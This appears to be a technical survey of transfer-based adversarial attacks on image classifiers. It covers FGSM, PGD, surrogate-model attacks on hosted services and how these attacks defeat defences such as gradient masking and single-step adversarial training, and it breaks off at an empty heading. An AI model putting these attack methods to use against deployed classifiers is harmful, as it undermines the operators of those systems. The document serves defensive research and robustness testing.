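# Defences against transferred adversarial examples: adversarial training, feature squeezing and certified robustness

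## Adversarial examples and attacks through a surrogate model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda with a pattern too faint for people to notice, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

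Adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares a perturbation on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then submits the altered input to someone else's model, the target. The target's operator can defend it by training it on adversarial examples, by removing detail from inputs before classifying them, or by using methods that come with a proof that small changes will not alter the answer. Most of the evidence on how well these defences work concerns image classifiers.

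### The definition and the budget

Take a classifier f, an input x and the correct label y. Training relies on a loss L, a number that is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct label and large when it does not. Training changes the model so as to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the model alone and changes the input so as to raise it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define the attacker's problem in essentially this way:

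x′ = arg max L(f(z), y), over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker wants the input z with the highest loss among all inputs within distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. The attack succeeds only if the model's label for x′ differs from y, however high the loss is.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the input that would make the model predict it. Researchers studying defences mostly fix a limit ε on the size of the change instead, and count how often the model still classifies correctly.

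The perturbation budget stands in for a requirement that is much harder to write down, that a person would still see the same thing in the picture. Real attackers don't have to stay within it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A defence that holds within a small budget may not stop such changes.

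Two measures of distance are common. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker changes them by +0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is the size of the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of a perturbation can differ more in larger images. Shifting all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 but an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 in both norms. Of these two changes, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits only the first, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 permits only the second, so robustness measured in one norm is little evidence of robustness in the other.

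### Datasets and measures

Most results in this field come from experiments on four datasets of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale and 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, also 32 × 32 pixels, in 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers often resize or crop to 224 × 224 pixels.

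Goodfellow and colleagues point out that each MNIST pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", so a person can read a digit through quite heavy interference. Experiments on MNIST therefore use budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm. Budgets for photographs are far smaller, and researchers tend to write them as fractions of 255, the top value in an 8-bit image. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use 16/255, or about 0.06, on ImageNet-type images.

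Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and it means little unless both are stated. The attack success rate is the share of submitted adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. If a model classifies 95 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 40 after it, its clean accuracy is 95%, its robust accuracy is 40% and the attack success rate is 60%. That 60% can include images the model misclassified before the attack.

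### FGSM and PGD

Solving the attacker's problem exactly is out of reach for a large network, so attackers approximate. The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter.
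3. Keep only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the image.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

Apart from the clipping, this fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

If the gradient for four pixels is (0.2, −0.001, 3, −0.05) and ε is 0.1, the changes are +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. The sizes of the gradient values are ignored because an ℓ∞ constraint limits each pixel separately, so every pixel can change by the full ε. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other perturbation within this limit would increase it more. Small changes also add up across pixels, so the output of a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m changes by εmn. With 784 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the output changes by 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

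FGSM takes only one step, but at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a targeted form for an attacker who wants one particular wrong label. It computes the gradient of the loss for that label and subtracts its sign.

Real networks are not straight lines, and the gradient at x can be a poor guide a full ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

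1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Take an FGSM step of size α, with α smaller than ε.
3. Move any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection, Π.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

With ε = 0.03, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has drifted to 0.54 goes back to 0.53.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks it found were far apart, but the loss values at those peaks were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The results are decent evidence for this, but they don't rule out an isolated higher peak that no run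 reached.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the target model's weights can compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD require and attack the model directly, which is called a white-box attack. Few real attackers have the weights, but researchers assume they do because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should withstand the rest. They should also assume that the attacker knows the defence. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

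A query-based attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If the target model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between two labels, which is slower. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. OWASP, a software security foundation, assumes thousands in *Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange security guide.

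In gray-box cases, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model. For example, the attacker may know the architecture or the kind of training data but not the weights.

The attacker's queries leave a record, and the operator can slow the attack by limiting the query rate. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query a minute, which gives the operator time to notice. The operator can also hide the confidence scores or watch for long series of near-identical inputs.

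Rate limits, hidden scores and checks on input series do not stop an attacker from preparing a transfer attack, because the whole search takes place on a surrogate model on the attacker's own computer. The target model receives only the finished input. OWASP puts the number of queries at zero and removes these three controls from its list for this case. It adds protection against model theft, because the ideal surrogate is a copy of the target model. An attacker without a copy can download an open model that does a similar job or train one on data collected for the purpose.

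An attacker who uses a surrogate gives up reliability. Wang and colleagues generated perturbations on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and tested them on other models, including VGG-16, an older network of the same broad kind, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different architecture. The table shows attack success rates on 1,000 ImageNet-type images at ε = 16/255.

| Attack, made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
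|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterative FGSM (PGD without the random start) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| GRA, which also uses gradients at neighbouring points | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

Repeating the step doubles the success rate on the surrogate and lowers it everywhere else in the table. An attack that is strong in the white-box setting can transfer poorly, so transferred iterative FGSM is not a hard test of a defence. Attacks designed to transfer succeed far more often. Even the 7.5% success rate, about one submission in thirteen, may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, such as a spammer, though it is a considerable obstacle to someone with a single attempt.

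### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found transfer while testing whether adversarial examples were specific to a single network. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, trained separate networks on each half, and made the smallest perturbations that caused one network to misclassify every image. A network trained on the other half misclassified 5.9% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size, so the effect was real but small. When they enlarged the same perturbations by more than half, the other network's error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of that size. The direction of the perturbations evidently transferred, but the minimal versions were usually too small to fool the other network.

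A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models also tend to give the same wrong answer. They tested a much simpler linear classifier on adversarial examples made on a deep maxout network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Unrelated errors would not produce that much agreement, and researchers went on to study its causes.

Adversarial examples also transfer between models that are not neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested five kinds of MNIST classifier against each other, along with an ensemble of all five. Decision trees were the most vulnerable, misclassifying between 47% and 89% of the examples made on other kinds of model. The deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 1% and 38%.

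### Attacks on hosted services

In these laboratory experiments, the researchers had both models in hand. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers whose internals they could not see. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a network and returned only labels. To build a surrogate, they had the service label 150 digit images and trained a small network on the answers. They then shifted each image in the direction to which that network was most sensitive and asked for labels again. They went through six rounds of this process.

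The surrogate reached only 81% accuracy, compared with 95% for the hosted model. The hosted model still misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the surrogate using FGSM at ε = 0.3. When the experimenters started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy was only 67%, but the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time. A surrogate can be much less accurate than its target and still work for an attack, as long as their decision boundaries are roughly the same.

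Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%, when the surrogate was a logistic regression model trained with 800 queries.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the budget was large and the task was MNIST. The experimenters attacked models in their own accounts, which the services had trained on data the experimenters supplied. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that this Google service was a different product from Cloud Vision, the ready-made classifier that Google trained on its own data. The attack was also a hybrid, since it needed queries to build the surrogate but not to fool the target. A limit of one query a minute would have stretched those 800 queries to about thirteen hours, but would not have hindered an attacker who started from a downloaded model.

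Papernot and colleagues then tried the method on models with defences. One defence was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. FGSM mostly failed when computed on the distilled network itself but worked when computed on an undefended surrogate. The defence had flattened the gradients near the data without removing the adversarial examples, which is known as gradient masking.

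They saw something similar in a network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15. When attacked at ε = 0.3, it misclassified 10% of the examples made on itself and 39% of those made on a surrogate. When the network was trained at ε = 0.3 instead, both error rates fell to about 1%. So a transfer attack, though nominally weaker than a white-box attack, can expose flaws in a defence that appears robust to white-box attacks. A stronger white-box attack than FGSM would presumably have found some of the same flaws.

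### The defences, and two guides to them

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. A variant takes those examples from other models, so that the training resembles a transfer attack. Feature squeezing removes detail from the input, for instance by rounding pixel values, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. Purification uses a second, learned model to try to restore the clean image. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common answer, which yields a guarantee that holds with high probability. Deterministic certificates bound how much the network's output can change when the input changes by at most ε.

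Official advice differs on which of these defences to use. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST in March 2025, single out three classes as having proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which covers much of the work on deterministic certificates. They judge defences by whether they have withstood attack. Many others passed weak tests and then failed against adaptive attacks, including thirteen in one study. But adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs, smoothing certifies only some of the test inputs, and formal verification scales badly to large networks.

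OWASP lists a wider range of controls against evasion, including adversarial training, input distortion (noise, smoothing or JPEG compression), distillation and feature squeezing, but no certified methods. It lists feature squeezing as a detector, in which the defender runs the model on both the original and the squeezed input and treats a large disagreement between the outputs as a sign of attack.

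Part of the gap exists because OWASP is compiling measures that an engineer can combine, and a filter that catches careless attackers may be worth including. An attacker who works from a surrogate may well not know that the filter is there, which is a reason to test such filters against transferred perturbations. But the attacker could guess, so the filters shouldn't be trusted on that basis. OWASP's list of ways to make a model more robust also includes gradient masking, with a caution about its limits, nearly a decade after Papernot and colleagues showed how an attacker can use a surrogate to get around it.

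## Why perturbations transfer between models

A transfer attack works only if the target model reacts to a perturbation roughly as the surrogate did. The attacker never sees the target's gradients, so nothing in the attack guarantees this. Researchers have traced the similarity to the models' gradients, their decision boundaries and the data both models learn from. These explanations overlap, and none covers every case.

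### Gradient size and alignment

The simplest account treats the target's loss as a straight line near the input. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive it as follows. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the input x, ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss, and δ the perturbation. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · g

The inner product δ · g multiplies the change in each pixel by the target's sensitivity to that pixel, then adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know g. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best available choice is to spend the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient, so δ = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖. Substituting this gives

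increase in the target's loss ≈ ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has θ = 0 and gets the full ε‖g‖, so cos θ is the fraction of the white-box gain that survives the transfer.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the target model's loss gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the perturbation has length ε = 0.1. A white-box attack raises the target's loss by 0.5. An attack computed on a surrogate with gradient (4, 3) raises it by 0.48, because the cosine between the two gradients is 0.96. If the surrogate's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is zero, and the attack leaves the target's loss unchanged even though it raises the surrogate's by 0.5.

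Under an ℓ∞ budget, only the signs of ĝ matter, as in FGSM. Perturbing a pixel raises the target's loss if the two gradients agree in sign there and lowers it if they disagree, in proportion to the target's sensitivity to that pixel. The attacker therefore needs the right signs mainly on the pixels to which the target is most sensitive.

The size of g depends only on the target. If it doubles, the damage from a surrogate at any given angle also doubles. Demontis and colleagues tested this by training several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines, each with strong and with weak regularisation, which penalises complexity. They trained the surrogates and targets on different images and sent the targets no queries. Within each kind, the strongly regularised target had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Across pairs of models, the cosine between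 their gradients correlated with the share of white-box damage that transferred. They found broadly the same pattern in Android malware classifiers.

Gradient size is a poor way to compare the vulnerability of different kinds of model. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

The surrogate's complexity also matters because it affects how stable the loss surface is. Retraining a flexible model on a fresh sample of data can change its loss surface a great deal, so a perturbation that produced a high loss before may no longer do so. The target is in effect another such retraining. In experiments, strongly regularised surrogates had more stable loss surfaces, and attacks built on them transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. The largest networks tested had two hidden layers, so this is weak evidence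 about which large image network makes the best surrogate.

### Nearby decision boundaries

The gradient account fits results on ImageNet poorly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five networks and found their gradients almost perpendicular to one another. By the formula above, very little should transfer. Yet when they used one network to optimise a perturbation for each of 100 images that all five classified correctly, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the perturbed images correctly.

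Gradients that are almost perpendicular may still overlap enough to explain part of the transfer. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.03 is close to zero but ten times larger than chance. The perturbations were also large, with a root mean square of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, and a linear approximation of the loss is poor at that distance.

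Liu and colleagues looked instead at where each network's classification changes. They varied a photograph of an anemone fish within a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random perpendicular direction. The region in which a network classified the image correctly had nearly the same outline for all five networks, and it was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. Even moving against the gradient, which should at first raise VGG-16's confidence in the correct label, left the region sooner than moving in the random direction. The test covers only one plane through one image, so it illustrates the idea more than it proves it.

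In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distances between models' decision boundaries over the MNIST test set. For two undefended neural networks, the average ℓ2 distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 from a test image to the first network's boundary, and 0.32 between the two networks' boundaries. An attacker who makes a perturbation about a fifth larger than needed to cross the surrogate's boundary will therefore often cross the target's too. This fits the early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which minimal perturbations rarely transferred but often did once enlarged. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions towards real images of other digits. Support vector machines were an exception when used as surrogates, perhaps because of how they were implemented.

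Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many separate directions an attacker can use. The squared cosines between a gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If a perturbation must have a cosine of at least α with the gradient to fool the model, at most 1/α² of these directions can work, or 25 when α is 0.2. For two fully connected MNIST networks, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two such adversarial subspaces are more likely to overlap when they have more dimensions.

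The result is weaker than it first appears. Perturbations could have an ℓ2 length of up to 5, enough to shift every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.18. For convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time, an average of 15 directions worked on the surrogate, but only about two transferred.

### Fragile patterns in the data

None of this explains why separately trained models end up with similar boundaries. One clue is that an attacker may not need a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of threes and sevens along the line between the average three and the average seven. This cut accuracy from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one, although people could still read the digits.

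The same researchers then built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate images of threes from sevens, and perturbations transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Next they altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in threes and matching signs in sevens. A linear model can't use this cue, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and classify the image by the sign of the product. Both models remained easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one didn't work on the other. This suggests that two accurate but vulnerable models share weaknesses only if they have learned similar things.

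Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models share predictive but fragile patterns. Let a feature be any function φ of the input, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The feature is useful if y · φ(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker changes each input, within the budget, to make y · φ(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so a network learns non-robust features along with robust ones such as ears and tails. If two networks rely on the same non-robust feature, an attacker who flips it affects both.

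Their main experiment went like this:

1. Take each CIFAR-10 training image and choose a new label for it.
2. Perturb the image slightly so that an ordinary network predicts the new label.
3. Store the image under the new label, which looks wrong to a person.
4. Train a fresh network on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

With new labels chosen at random, the fresh network reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. A second version tested whether this was because some visible features had leaked into the new labels. It gave all images in a class the label of the same other class, so a network relying on the visible content would learn the wrong answer every time. The network still reached 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

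To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the second dataset, made with a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this dataset. The theory predicts this, but five architectures are too few to rule out some other similarity to ResNet-50 as the common cause.

Ilyas and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover all adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate examples that exploit patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws specific to one set of weights. They measured how much each successful example changed the average output of four other networks, which differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. A sizeable share of examples barely affected those networks when only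 small perturbations were allowed, but most affected them when larger ones were.

Defining a bug as something that doesn't transfer explains nothing by itself, so the other test matters more. It applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Examples built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time. Perturbations that fool only one model also seem to be easily disrupted by changes to the image.

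### Overfitting to the surrogate, and six remedies

This helps to explain why iterative FGSM transfers worse than the single-step version. Each step follows the surrogate's gradient at a new point, and part of that gradient comes from quirks the target doesn't have. After enough steps, the attack may have overfitted to the surrogate by climbing a narrow peak that exists only there, much as a model overfits when it memorises its training data. Liu and colleagues saw such a spot in their anemone fish plane, where VGG-16's correct region had a small hole that none of the other networks had.

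Another reason may simply be the step size. Wang and colleagues used ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. FGSM moves nearly every pixel to the limit in a single step.

Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families. For each family, the table gives the untargeted method with the best overall average in their tests and its success rate on two undefended targets. The surrogate is ResNet-50 except in the last row, where the attack used four convolutional networks, including VGG-16.

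| Family | What the attacker changes | Best method | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How gradients turn into steps | MEF | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| Input transformation | The image used to compute the gradient | OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Objective | The quantity to maximise | BFA | 94.1% | 52.7% |
| Generator | A trained network makes the perturbation | LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% |
| Surrogate | The surrogate's weights or its backward pass | DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% |
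| Ensemble | The number of surrogates | MBA | used as surrogate | 53.7% |

Gradient methods smooth the path of the attack. The best known adds momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Components that keep changing sign cancel out, while steady ones build up. This alone nearly doubles iterative FGSM's success rate on ViT, though from a very low base. Later methods such as MEF search for broad, flat peaks, where a small difference between the two models' loss surfaces weakens the attack less.

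Input-transformation methods compute gradients on resized, shifted, rotated or mixed copies of the image and combine them. A network that receives a rotated image behaves like a slightly different network, so these methods in effect attack many models at once with little computation. They also discard perturbations that fail under small transformations, which Crawford and colleagues found to be specific to one model. OPS extends this approach by combining many transformations with random perturbations.

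An attacker can also replace the usual loss. These objective methods typically disrupt features in a network's middle layers, which different architectures are more likely to share than the final scores. Alternatively, the attacker can train a separate network, called a generator, on many images to produce perturbations directly. Surrogate methods alter the model used to craft the perturbations. DRA, for instance, fine-tunes this model so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely, and other methods let more of the gradient flow through certain connections.

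Ensemble methods search for one perturbation that fools several surrogates. Liu and colleagues averaged the outputs of four networks and attacked the average. A held-out fifth network classified at most 6% of the perturbed images correctly, and the perturbations were smaller than those the single-surrogate attack had needed.

The rows are not a fair comparison, because many of the newer methods compute far more gradients per image, and an attacker can combine methods from different families. Wang and colleagues also found that several published methods do worse than older ones under equal conditions. Still, an attacker with one ordinary surrogate now routinely achieves success rates above 90% on VGG-16, and OPS does nearly as well on ViT.

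### Forcing a chosen label

The results in the table count any wrong answer as a success. Targeted attacks, which require one particular wrong answer, transfer less well. When Liu and colleagues made targeted examples using a single network, other networks gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time. When they used four networks together, a fifth gave the chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time.

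Untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones because they only have to leave the region of the correct label, and the edges of that region nearly coincide across models. A targeted attack has to land inside the region of a particular wrong label, and the regions further out differ much more between models. In the anemone fish plane, no network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, so an attack confined to that plane could not have reached most targets.

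This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that two models often make the same mistake. Models can have the same nearest wrong label, but the attacker doesn't get to choose it. As the anemone fish image was moved along VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets first misclassified it as an orange. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose target labels far in meaning from the true ones, which made those targets harder to reach.

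They also tried Clarifai, a commercial image service whose model and training data they did not know. They judged that 76% of the targeted images made on four networks received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the intended one.

Targeted attacks have since improved. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OPS made VGG-16 output the attacker's chosen label only 19.7% of the time, and ViT 13.0%. L2T, which learns which transformations to combine at each step, succeeded 80.5% and 41.5% of the time, respectively. These attacks ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

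### What remains disputed

Researchers disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that they rest on the same underlying patterns as robust features. If so, a defence can't simply remove the non-robust features and keep the robust ones. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes work from 2023 that treats non-robust features as shortcuts useful only in supervised training, where a model learns from labelled examples. Models trained in other ways might then share fewer of them.

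It's also unclear how alike two models must be for perturbations to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function but have differently oriented internal representations. Any change to the input affects both outputs identically, while a change to one network's internal representation will usually not work on the other. By this argument, similar outputs around the input are enough for an input perturbation to transfer, even if the internal representations differ.

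A shared origin seems to be one reason models produce similar outputs. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer success depended heavily on the pair of detectors. Sharing an underlying network mattered more for one attack, while sharing pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients or representations, so the mechanism is a guess.

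Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial examples transfer better between similar architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between similar models, such as a small and a larger vision transformer. Earlier, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 more often than those made on larger ResNets, by one to four percentage points. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds almost no similarity in where ordinary classifiers are sensitive, and weak transfer between them under plain PGD. It finds more similarity among adversarially trained classifiers.

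Attackers cannot yet predict from theory whether a given perturbation will work on an unseen model. In *Contract And Conquer*, however, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) prove that their attack succeeds within a fixed number of rounds, under certain assumptions about the surrogate. After each failure they query the target model, retrain the surrogate on the target's output and narrow the search. The guarantee depends on those queries, which a pure transfer attack does not make.

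The deepfake study implies that an attack's low success rate may mean only that the surrogate was a poor match for the target. Testers should therefore try other surrogates before crediting the defence.

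## Adversarial training on the model's own perturbations

In standard adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current model on each batch of images and updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples. How well the defence works depends heavily on the attack used. A model trained against a strong attack should also resist perturbations made on a surrogate model, but one trained against a weak attack can learn to resist only that attack and remain vulnerable to transferred perturbations.

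### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on images as they are. Mądry and colleagues instead lower the average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the perturbation, and E for the average over labelled images. The attacker solves the inner maximisation over δ, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over θ.

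Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on an image and 4 on the worst perturbed version of it, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.9. The second model is better under the min-max objective because it is much harder to attack, even though its slightly higher loss on the clean image makes it worse under the ordinary training objective.

### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. One step of training goes like this:

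1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven steps of PGD against the current model, each of size 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower it.
5. Discard the perturbed images and go on to the next batch.

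The perturbations have to be recomputed after each update because the update changes the model, and old perturbations may no longer fool it. The trainer doesn't need several random starts per image, since each epoch (one pass through the training data) uses a new start for every image.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut. If the loss is smooth and δ is the maximiser, the gradient computed at x + δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition strictly holds, because common network components put kinks in the loss and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. However, the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training in the experiments, so the shortcut seems to work in practice.

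### Why the defence should cover transferred perturbations

The objective doesn't depend on how an attacker found the perturbation δ. If the highest loss within the budget is m, every perturbation within the budget produces a loss of at most m, whether it came from the model's own gradients or from a surrogate. The usual loss for classifiers is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. When m is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct label keeps more than half the probability under any allowed perturbation, so the model's answer can't change.

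PGD may miss the highest point, so this argument gives reason to expect protection but does not prove it. Mądry and colleagues therefore also measured transfer. The table gives the robust accuracy of their PGD-trained networks.

| Perturbation | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD, white-box | 89.3% | 45.8% |
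| FGSM, from a separately trained copy | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| Strongest PGD, from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| PGD, from an undefended copy | not given | 86.0% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations from an undefended copy reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, while those from a copy with the same adversarial training reduced it by 23 points. An attacker who suspects that the target has had adversarial training would therefore do better to train the surrogate the same way. These results fit the finding in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that adversarially trained classifiers resemble each other more than ordinary ones do.

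The transfer figures somewhat overstate the defence's robustness, because plain FGSM and PGD transfer much less well than later methods. The white-box accuracy of 45.8% is a safer guide to how accurate the model might be under a strong transfer attack at this budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, reports a similar 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model it lists from this work, even under a much stronger set of attacks.

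### How single-step training fails

Seven PGD steps make each update take several times more computation. Replacing them with one FGSM step would reduce this, but when Mądry and colleagues tried it at larger perturbation budgets, the network overfitted to the FGSM examples and showed no robustness to PGD. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and the substitution does less harm.

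*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained what goes wrong by studying Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on single-step perturbations of up to 16/256. They generated these with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This training made the network robust to single-step attacks. Multi-step attacks still worked but transferred poorly, so Kurakin and his co-authors had expected the network to resist transfer attacks as well.

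The table shows top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's top-ranked label is wrong. The clean error rates cover the full test set, and the others cover 10,000 random test images perturbed by the same single-step attack at 16/256.

| Perturbation made on | Error of ordinary Inception v3 | Error of adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 22.0% | 22.0% |
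| The target itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 42.1% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training appears to have removed almost all of the damage from the white-box attack, since error is less than five points above the clean figure. It has removed only about a third of the damage from the attack transferred from Inception v4. The ordinary network is most vulnerable to perturbations made on itself, but the adversarially trained network is more vulnerable to those made on Inception v4, so an attacker does better without access to its weights.

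#### The degenerate minimum

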